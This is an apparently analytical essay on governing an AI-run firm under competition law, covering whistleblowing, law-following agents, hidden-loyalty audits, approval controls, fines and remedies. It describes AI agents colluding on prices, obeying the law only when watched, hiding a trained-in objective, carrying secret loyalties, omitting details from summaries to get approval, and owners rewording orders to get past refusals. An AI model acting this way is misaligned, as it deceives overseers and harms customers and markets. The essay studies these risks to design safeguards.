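The new AI laws protect whistleblowers mostly on safety matters. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) says SB 53 protects people who disclose significant health and safety risks from frontier models. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), while Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, update the employee who made the report every month, and give their officers and directors a summary every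 quarter. This would work well in a company with thousands of employees, but in a firm with twelve, the directors could probably guess who had complained, and the complaint might be about some of them.

Someone who reports a cartel can rely on older laws. Since 2020 a federal statute has prohibited retaliation against employees and contractors who report criminal antitrust offences, and in 2025 the Justice Department began offering them a share of the resulting fine. Including contractors is especially important here because a technician at Firm A's cloud provider, an engineer at the model's developer, or an accountant who prepares its tax return may be able to see the firm's secrets. Authorities should advertise to these people directly, and legislators should protect them even if they have no contract with Firm A.

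Auditors need protection too. AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees when they report that the auditor has broken its own rules. It does not extend that protection to an employee who reports a crime by the client, though other laws may.

An AI agent could also raise the alarm, but an owner can delete an agent that complains, and no employment law will prevent the deletion. The agent's warning should therefore go automatically to an outside reviewer as well as the board. A human should check the warning before anyone makes an accusation, because agents misread evidence and people can plant evidence for them to find. If Firm A's agents produced a hundred false alarms for every real one, the reviewer would soon stop reading the warnings carefully.

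### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues make a more ambitious proposal, that every AI agent should behave like an employee who won't break the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* summarises their position as requiring agents to reject illegal actions even when these would benefit the person they work for. The argument starts from the law of agency, under which a human agent who commits a crime for an employer remains responsible for it. This keeps the employer from profiting by passing the harm to others. If software does the same job without this obligation, the employer is freer to profit in that way than it was with human staff.

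Under the proposal, a developer trains the AI agent to refuse, and a legislature could require this of agents in sensitive jobs. In Firm A's case, the pricing agent would refuse to email the rival, and the mail filter would refuse to search for a minister's secrets. The proposal does not require deciding whether an AI agent is a person or can deserve punishment.

Critics object that the law was written for people. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when a human takes them but damaging when AI systems take them at great speed or scale. For example, an agent might flood a regulator with thousands of honest technical objections without breaking any law. The paper also raises the familiar problem of proving intent.

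Legal uncertainty is a further problem. A court can take years to decide whether a loyalty rebate is unlawful, and an agent that refused every doubtful rebate would deprive customers of many lawful discounts. It would be better for the agent to refuse outright only when the offence is clear, as with bribery, blackmail and price-fixing, and to send doubtful cases to a human lawyer.

An owner can also try to get around the refusal. If an agent refuses 99% of the time and the owner rewords the order 100 times, the chance that it complies at least once is about 63%, assuming the attempts are independent. The firm should record every refusal and send the record to the board, because ninety-nine refused orders are strong evidence of what the owner wanted. The owner could also divide a crime among several agents so that each sees only an innocent part. For example, one agent looks up a mayor's debts,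 another drafts a friendly letter and a third chooses when to send it.

Finally, an agent may obey the law only while it thinks someone is watching, as some models' reasoning in the vending machine tests suggested. Refusal is still useful despite these problems. Companies benefit from human employees who say no, even though they also misjudge the law and sometimes give in to pressure. But a board should treat a law-following agent as one safeguard among several and keep the payment limits and outside inspections it would want without one.

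### Audits for hidden loyalty

An AI agent might obey one person's unlawful orders while refusing everyone else's. Hadshar calls this a secret loyalty and compares such a system to a human spy, who appears to do a job while serving somebody else. She considers audits for hidden goals, together with strong internal security, among the more promising ways to prevent one person from misusing a company's AI.

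In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to audit the model. The three teams with access to its internal workings and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not. The experiment covered only four teams and one objective, and a more capable model might hide its goals better. Still, the result suggests that an auditor who can only question Firm A's agents will learn too little.

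An auditor could begin by sending the agents orders that nobody in the firm may lawfully give, such as to delete evidence, and varying only the name of the sender. If the agents comply in 30 of 100 trials under the owner's name and in 2 of 100 under another director's, the owner has an influence that the board should investigate. Ordinary orders are a poor test because the agents are supposed to obey the owner's lawful instructions.

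This test would miss a loyalty that appears only after a secret phrase or during a rare event, such as a vote to dismiss the owner. The auditor should therefore also trace who could change the model, its training data and its instructions. If Firm A rents its model, the developer has to open its records too, because the loyalty could be to someone there.

Hadshar warns that a secret loyalty could escape even rigorous testing, especially if one company's AI is far more advanced than the tools available to outsiders. People in power might also remove the safeguards once they became inconvenient. Firm A's contract with a city could require the firm to notify the city immediately if it cancels an audit or dismisses the auditor, so that the city still has time to act.

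### An approval table for Firm A

Directors cannot approve everything the agents do, so they should identify the few decisions through which the firm could gain power unlawfully and require two named people to approve each one. At least one of the two should not depend on the owner for a job.

| Decision | Who must approve | What agents may do alone | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a company, hiring its team or licensing its technology | An independent director and the finance chief | Gather public information and estimate a price | The purpose, the HHI before and after, and the alternatives considered |
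| Political spending, lobbying and payments to former officials | An independent director and the general counsel | Follow bills and draft letters | The recipient, the amount, the public decision concerned and the total for the year |
| Searching for or keeping information about an official | The general counsel and the customer's security officer | Scan messages for viruses | The name searched, the reason, the results and the deletion date |
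| Contacting a rival about prices, bids or customers | An independent director and outside counsel | Nothing | The full exchange, its lawful purpose and any later price change |
| Changing the agents' legal limits or deleting their logs | An independent director and the head of security | Propose a change | The old and new text, who asked for it and the test results |

Most contacts with rivals about prices should never be approved, but the row exists because some are lawful, such as when Firm A sells threat data to a smaller rival and the two must agree on a price. Under this system, the mail server would have held the pricing agent's March 2 email until two people read it. No cartel would have formed unless they approved it, and then a prosecutor would have two human defendants who knew what they were approving.

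The workload is manageable if the table stays short. Suppose a month brings two acquisitions or licences, 30 political payments, 200 requests to search for an official and 20 contacts with rivals. If two approvers each spend an average of 15 minutes on every decision, the 252 decisions take 126 hours of human work, less than one full-time job. If the firm added ordinary purchases and the total rose to 10,000 a month, an approver working 160 hours would have under a minute for each, and the signatures would mean little.

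Agents could avoid the table's thresholds by splitting a $300,000 donation into thirty payments of $10,000, so any spending threshold has to apply to the yearly total for each recipient and the people connected to it. The limits also have to be enforced outside the agents' control, so the bank should refuse a political payment without two signatures, and the approvers should sign with physical security keys that no agent can operate. Each approver should read the original message or contract, because an agent trying to get a signature could leave details that might make them refuse out of its summary.

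The auditor can test these controls without warning. The auditor could use the owner's account to order the agents to prepare a $50,000 donation to a mayor's campaign with only one approval, and see whether the bank stops it. The auditor should then ask the two approvers to explain a few decisions they signed the month before. If neither can say why the firm searched for a councillor's name, the board should replace them or shorten the table until they have time to read what they sign.

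## Choosing penalties and remedies

When a firm's internal checks fail or its owner switches them off, a court or competition authority has to decide how to punish the firm and how to restore competition in its market. These are different tasks, because a firm can pay a heavy fine and still keep the customers it gained by cheating.

### How large a fine has to be

A fine deters a firm that cares only about money if the fine, multiplied by the chance of paying it, is larger than the gain. If Firm A's cartel keeps prices 10% higher for five years, the extra $600 million a year adds up to $3 billion. With a 20% chance of getting caught, the fine must exceed $3 billion ÷ 0.2, or $15 billion, to deter it.

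The legal limits are far lower. EU law caps a fine at 10% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year, about $600 million for Firm A. The Sherman Act caps a company's fine at $100 million, but US prosecutors can instead ask for twice the gain, here $6 billion, if they can prove the gain to a jury. Customers can also sue for their losses, which US law triples.

| Penalty | Most that Firm A could pay | Chance of getting caught needed to deter it |
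|---|---|---|
| EU fine | $0.6 billion | Not even certainty is enough |
| EU fine and full compensation to customers | $3.6 billion | Above 83% |
| US fine at the ordinary maximum | $0.1 billion | Not even certainty is enough |
| US fine of twice the gain | $6 billion | Above 50% |
| US fine of twice the gain and triple damages | $15 billion | Above 20% |

The totals with compensation assume that every customer sues and wins in full, which rarely happens. The EU cap especially benefits a company that sells in only one market. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the starting point for a fine can be up to 30% of yearly sales in the cartel's market, multiplied by the number of years. That would be $9 billion for Firm A, but the cap removes more than nine-tenths of it. A conglomerate with $200 billion in turnover could pay the full $9 billion for the same cartel.

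The 10% price increase in the example is conventional. According to the American Antitrust Institute (2014), US sentencing policy assumes that price-fixing gains a firm 10% of the selling price on average, and enforcers almost always use this number when they negotiate fines. The true figure may be higher. Compass Lexecon (2024), an economic consultancy, cites a review by Connor in which the median overcharge was 25%. At that rate, Firm A would gain $7.5 billion, and the fine would have to exceed $37.5 billion.

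The chance of getting caught is harder to estimate. Combe, Monnier and Legal (2008), in *Cartels*, put it at 12.9% to 13.3% a year in the European Union, and an earlier American study put it at 13% to 17% at most. A cartel that faces a 13% risk every year has about a 50% chance of getting caught within five years, so a fine of twice the gain would almost be enough to deter it. But both studies used only cartels that authorities had caught. If three in five cartels are hidden too well to ever be found, the overall five-year chance falls to 20%. Ormosi, in *A tip of the iceberg?*, tries to account for undetected cartels with methods that ecologists use to estimate how many animals they have never caught.

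Raising the maximum fine helps only up to a point, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If Firm A has $4 billion, a $15 billion fine deters it no more than a $4 billion fine would, and bankruptcy could interrupt its customers' protection. The owner may also have taken the profits out years earlier. Catching more cartels would ease both problems, because a smaller fine would then be enough to deter them. Authorities could, for instance, reward whistleblowers and let the first cartel member to confess escape the fine. If that doubled the chance of detection to 40%, the necessary fine would fall to $7.5 billion.

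### An experiment with fast penalties

An AI agent that maximises profit may respond to penalties more predictably than an optimistic manager. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested this with pairs of language models that ran competing firms. Each firm sold two products and decided every round how much of each to make, and the total supply determined the price. The firms could not send each other messages, but they could still divide the market by each concentrating on a different product.

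The researchers compared three groups of firms. The first had no rules, and the second received a written ban on collusion. In the third, a program checked the market data against fixed thresholds and punished firms that crossed them. It began with a warning, then took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and could eventually suspend a firm from the market. Firms could earn credits towards lower fines by returning to competition. The rules were public, and each firm saw its own standing before making a decision.

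| Result over 90 runs for each set of rules | No rules | Written ban | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |

The written ban had little effect on average, but results varied by model. Under the ban, the score for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini rose from 2.93 to 3.60, while the score for xAI's Grok-4 Fast fell from 3.20 to 2.40. A city should therefore not accept an instruction to obey competition law as proof that Firm A's agents will obey it. Penalties, by contrast, reduced the score in all six combinations of models.

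The penalties worked because the program used them often. It issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and punished at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues apply the same condition for deterrence as in Firm A's case, but to the profit from each round. Because the first penalty took effect after about five rounds on average, the fines did not have to offset years of undetected gains. A competition authority that could read Firm A's prices and bids every week could likewise deter it with much smaller fines than one that stepped in after five years.

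Unlike any real authority, the program could punish a pattern in the market without proving an agreement. Two firms that specialise in different products without communicating have usually broken no US law, and they may specialise because each makes its own product more cheaply. The score also relied on much the same measurements as the program, so an agent that learned to stay just below the thresholds would look more competitive than it was. The researchers used trial runs to choose the settings, but collected the reported results afterwards. The markets had only two firms, with no contracts, newcomers or messages, so the experiment is better evidence for quick penalties than for any particular fine.

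### Matching the remedy to the offence

Courts can also change what a firm owns, through a structural remedy, or how it acts, through a behavioural remedy. The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed in its search case against Google, says that under US precedent a remedy in a monopolisation case should free the market from the unlawful conduct, end the monopoly, take away what the firm gained and prevent a repetition.

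| Remedy | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on exclusive deals | Contracts or rebates kept rivals out | The firm can spend its unlawful profits on winning the same customers |
| Forced access or interoperability | Rivals lack one input, such as threat data | Someone must set the price and protect secrets |
| Court-appointed monitor | Outsiders cannot see whether the firm complies | The monitor may depend on the firm for information |
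| Break-up | The firm will keep both the power and a reason to exclude rivals | Courts demand strong proof |
| Exclusion from public contracts | The firm cheated or threatened public bodies | There may be too few other suppliers |
| Disqualification or imprisonment | A person planned or approved the offence | There may be no such person |
| Dissolution | The company exists to break the law, or no human controls it | The owner can start again with a copy of the agents |

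### Bans, access and monitors in the Google cases

Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in search. Google paid phone makers, carriers and browser companies to make its search engine the exclusive default, and it paid Apple alone $20 billion in 2022. The contracts covered half of all searches in the market. In his remedies ruling of September 2025, Mehta banned exclusive contracts but let Google keep paying for default placement, as long as its partners can change the default every year.

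The states that sued with the Justice Department want an appeals court to stop the payments too. Otherwise, they argue, Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Dreid (2026), in *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Mehta accepted that a payment ban could help competition but rejected it because it might harm the companies that receive the money and, through them, buyers of phones and browsers. One study predicted that a ban would cut Google's market share but leave users worse off, since most prefer Google.

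The US Department of Justice replies that the study did not measure the long-term benefits of competition, and that Mehta's approach would give the most entrenched monopolists the weakest remedies. The objection is serious because Firm A could protect itself from a strict order by sharing its profits with enough innocent partners. But in cyber defence, a strict order might leave a hospital unprotected in the short term, and a court could not ignore that while it waited for competition to recover.

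Mehta's order also forces Google to help its rivals. Qualified competitors can get a one-time copy of some of Google's search index data, along with some data on how people use the search engine. They can also license Google's results for five years, but for no more than 40% of their searches in the first year and a smaller share later, so that they have to build their own systems. Firm A's rivals might need a different schedule. They learn about attacks mainly from their own customers, so their access to Firm A's threat data should last until they have enough customers to replace that data.

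A second case, on advertising technology, shows what a monitor could do at an AI-directed firm. In September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema ordered Google to stop tying its advertising exchange to the software publishers use to sell ad space. National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* reports that a monitor will have access to Google's documents, employees and source code. For each advertisement, publishers will get a file that lists the candidate prices, any adjustments and why the winner won.

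A court could require a similar file for every bid that Firm A's agents make, listing the prices they considered and the data they used. The monitor should then rerun some of the bids on a copy of the agents, because an agent's stated reason for a price may not be the real one.

It is too early to say whether these orders will work. An expert for the government estimated that ending one pricing rule would by itself cut Google's fee on the exchange from 20% to about 16.6%, but *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) argues that the two rulings together change very little about Google's monopolies.

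### Breaking up a firm whose agents are easy to copy

US judges have refused three times in a row to make a large technology company sell part of its business, according to Outlook Business' *Google Wins US Ad Tech Antitrust Case, Avoids Forced AdX Sale*. In the Meta case, the government failed to prove that the company held an unlawful monopoly. In the two Google cases, the judges wanted stronger proof that the unlawful conduct had caused the monopoly. Judge Brinkema wrote that "lack of trust alone" cannot justify a forced sale, and she called selling Google's ad exchange "incredibly messy and highly risky" (National Law Review's *Google Keeps AdX as Court Orders Behavioral Remedies in Ad-Tech Antitrust Case*).

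In one way, Firm A would be easier to break up than Google, because a court could give each of two successor companies a complete copy of Firm A's agents, their tools and their threat data. If the successors split the customers evenly, each would have 30% of the market and the HHI would fall from 4,200 to 2,400. The court would still have to divide the assets that can't be copied, mainly the contracts, the computing power and the few human experts.

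The HHI might overstate the improvement, because two identical agents with identical notes could set similar prices without communicating. Using different models may not solve this, since mixed pairs colluded about as much as pairs of the same model in the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues. The court should at least order the old pricing notes deleted and require each successor to write its own instructions without seeing the other's.

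Copying also makes a sale harder to enforce, because the former owner of an AI agent may keep a copy on a private server. The order should forbid the former owner to run any retained copy, and a monitor should check the former owner's spending on computing power. If Firm A rents its model, the court cannot transfer the model and needs the developer to license it to both successors. Each additional copy of a capable hacking system also gives criminals another chance to steal it.

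Some reformers would separate companies without waiting for them to break the law. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* suggests, for example, keeping cloud companies out of the market for AI models and stopping chip designers from investing in AI developers. Such rules would prevent one company from controlling an input that all its competitors need. They would also cut off a major source of money for smaller developers, so a legislature should know who else would fund them.

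### Exclusion, prison and dissolution

Firm A sells only to public bodies, so losing the right to bid could hurt it more than any fine. US agencies can bar a company from federal contracts, usually for up to three years, if its conduct shows that it is not a responsible supplier. EU countries can also exclude a company, but it may return early if it compensates its victims, cooperates with investigators and reforms itself.

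An immediate ban on all of Firm A's work would probably fail, because its three rivals have $4 billion in sales and would have to take over another $6 billion. If contracts last five years and a fifth expire each year, a ban on new contracts would move only $1.2 billion in the first year. The rivals would then have to grow by 30%, which is hard but more realistic. If they kept their relative sizes after Firm A left, their shares would be 50%, 25% and 25%, and the HHI would still be 3,750. A ban punishes Firm A and protects its customers from further cheating, but without newcomers it hardly makes the market more competitive. It must also cover the owner and the agents, or the same agents will soon bid again under a new company name.

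Prison works where fines don't, because an owner cannot pass a prison sentence on to the company. The Sherman Act allows up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for an individual. British courts can disqualify a director for up to 15 years over a breach of competition law. Prison and disqualification both require a responsible person. If the AI agents acted alone, the closest equivalent is an order forbidding the company to use them until an outside evaluator has tested a corrected version.

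Dissolution particularly suits a company without human members, because nobody there can promise to reform. In Delaware, the attorney general can ask a court to revoke the charter of a corporation that abuses its powers. The court then has to deal with the software, which could keep running under another company's name. In a 2021 settlement that offers a limited precedent, the FTC made the photo app company Everalbum delete face recognition models it had built with users' photos. Deletion works only if the authority finds every copy, so it should freeze the company's servers and bank accounts first. Firm A's customers would also need time to transfer their passwords and encryption keys to another supplier.

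### How long the cases take

The US government's case against Microsoft moved slowly for Netscape, the company it was supposed to help, though it is often held up as a success. The government sued in May 1998, alleging that Microsoft had used its Windows monopoly to crush Netscape's browser. A judge ordered a break-up in June 2000. A year later an appeals court overturned that order but upheld the finding that Microsoft had unlawfully maintained its monopoly. The settlement of November 2001 let computer makers promote competing software and required Microsoft to share technical information. By then the internet company AOL had bought Netscape, and Microsoft's browser dominated the market.

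| Step | Microsoft | Google search |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | May 1998 | October 2020 |
| Ruling that the company broke the law | April 2000 | August 2024 |
| Remedy | Settlement in November 2001 | Ruling in September 2025, final judgment in December 2025 |
| Appeal | Ended in June 2004 | Arguments due in January 2027 |

Some economists think the antitrust case made Microsoft too cautious to treat Google as it had treated Netscape. If so, the main beneficiary was a company that was still unknown in 1998, but we can't confirm this because we don't know what Microsoft would have done without the lawsuit.

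The Google search case has taken longer. It took almost five years to reach a remedies ruling, and the remedies then started slowly. *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (MacRumors, 2026) reported in May that Google had not yet had to share any data because nobody had settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or which competitors qualified. On October 30, Mehta was still worried about the delays (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*). The appeals court will hear arguments in January (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*) and could still overturn the whole judgment.

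AI changed the market while the case was in court. ChatGPT came out two years after the government sued, and by the time of the remedies ruling, Mehta regarded AI companies as a potential threat to Google's dominance. He cited their financial strength as one reason to worry less about Google continuing to pay for default placement. He also extended the order to Google's AI products so that Google could not make the same kind of exclusive deals for them.

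If training costs fell at the rate Goldstein and Salib cite, a model that cost $1 billion at the time of the complaint would have cost about $6 million by the remedies ruling 59 months later. If a court takes five years to decide a case against Firm A, the firm's monopoly or its rivals may be gone by then. Firm A's agents could also invent a new rebate the day after a judge bans the old one. An order should therefore prohibit the effect instead of listing forbidden contract terms. For example, it could ban any discount that forces an equally efficient rival to sell below cost.

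### Orders before the judgment and rules before the offence

US judges can issue temporary orders under section 4 of the Sherman Act while a case is pending. The European Commission can also issue temporary orders when it sees a likely infringement and a risk of serious, irreparable damage to competition, but it seldom does. In October 2019 it ordered the chip company Broadcom to suspend certain exclusivity terms, less than four months after opening its investigation. This was its first such order in 18 years. In December 2025, while still investigating Meta, Italy's competition authority told the company to suspend terms that kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp.

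A temporary order can be worthwhile even when the authority is far from sure of winning. Suppose Firm A has stopped selling threat data to a small rival. An order to resume sales for a year would cost Firm A $60 million, which is wasted if the firm is innocent. If it is guilty and there is no order, the rival closes and prices in the $10 billion market rise by 5%, so buyers pay $500 million more a year. The order is worth its cost if the chance of guilt is above 60 ÷ 560, or about 11%. Courts demand more certainty because temporary orders restrict companies that have not had a trial. A judge can reduce the harm from a mistake by reviewing the order every few months and requiring the rival to pay a fair price for the data.

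Another way to save time is to write the rules in advance. The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on very large platforms, or "gatekeepers", without requiring proof that they abused a dominant position. For example, a gatekeeper may not rank its own products above similar ones from competitors, and it must let users take their data elsewhere. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches, and systematic offenders risk structural remedies. The Commission opened investigations into Apple and Meta in March 2024. It fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million 13 months later, much faster than in the Google search case. But the gatekeepers' duties began only in March 2024, more than three years after the Commission proposed the law in December 2020.

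The act would not cover Firm A. A company normally becomes a gatekeeper if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and either is worth at least €75 billion or has at least €7.5 billion in yearly EU turnover. It must also provide one of the listed services, such as a search engine or an operating system. A legislature could write a narrower rule for suppliers that hold more than, say, 40% of a public security market. These suppliers would have to sell threat data to rivals on equal terms, accept an outside auditor and avoid exclusive contracts.

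Such a rule would sometimes prohibit harmless conduct or delay useful products. Apple postponed several features in Europe in 2024 and blamed the Digital Markets Act, although it had an interest in making the law unpopular. Rules set in advance are most useful where the harmful conduct is familiar and a mistaken ban would do little damage. Withholding threat data from a dependent competitor probably meets both conditions.

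### What it costs to act

A break-up can make production more expensive. If two successors to Firm A spend 4% more than one company did on the same $6 billion of work, public bodies lose $240 million a year. The break-up then saves them money only if competition removes more than 40% of a $600 million overcharge.

A breakup may also weaken security. If Firm A protects 60% of public bodies and a new kind of attack hits one of them at random, there is a 60% chance that Firm A sees it first and can warn its other clients. After an even split, each successor has only a 30% chance. The court can prevent most of this loss by requiring the successors to share attack data immediately, while barring them from sharing prices or bids.

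Politicians can also misuse antitrust law. In 1971 President Nixon and his aide Charles Colson discussed using the threat of antitrust suits to get better coverage from the television networks. A president could use an investigation in the same way against an AI company that has criticised the government. This is harder when enforcers are independent and publish their reasons. A court should ask for the same evidence whether or not the government likes the company.

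The power the state gains may be the hardest effect to reverse. If a ministry takes over Firm A's mail filters and agents, it can search officials' and journalists' messages as Firm A could, and it also commands the police. A court should therefore prefer to transfer the work to several competing suppliers. If the government has to run the service for a time, the court's order should set an end date, keep the limits on searches that applied to Firm A, and assign the audit to someone outside the ministry.

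### An order of action

The Supreme Court set priorities for antitrust remedies in 1911 and confirmed them in 1961. A remedy must first be effective. Among effective remedies, a court should choose the one that harms the public least, and only then consider the owners' property. For Firm A, this suggests the following order.

1. Preserve the agents' records and a working copy of the agents. Ask for a temporary order if a rival or customer could be lost before the judgment.
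2. Check that public bodies can keep essential services running without Firm A, with a second supplier or their own staff, before announcing anything that might interrupt its work.
3. Ban the unlawful conduct, and prosecute any person who planned or knowingly approved it.
4. Take away the gain through fines and compensation, including profits that the owner has already withdrawn where the law allows it. Let the firm pay in instalments if a single payment would stop it from protecting its customers.
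5. Give rivals the input they lack, under a monitor with fixed deadlines.
6. Break up the firm if competition has not recovered by a date in the original order.
7. Exclude the firm from new contracts if it threatens officials or breaks the order, and dissolve it if nobody in control can be trusted to obey.

The date in the sixth step avoids a problem in the Google search case. Mehta said he might reconsider the payment ban if competition did not recover, but he did not specify what the government would have to prove. Google argues that the government would first need to show that circumstances had changed. An order against Firm A could instead require the firm to split in two if it still wins more than half of all new contracts, by value, after two years. The authority should check that Firm A does not deliberately lose a few tenders shortly before the deadline.

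In a blackmail case, the authority should cut off the firm's access to officials' messages on the first day, even if this temporarily weakens the officials' protection against viruses. A firm that has threatened one official may also hold secrets about the judges and regulators who will decide its future.
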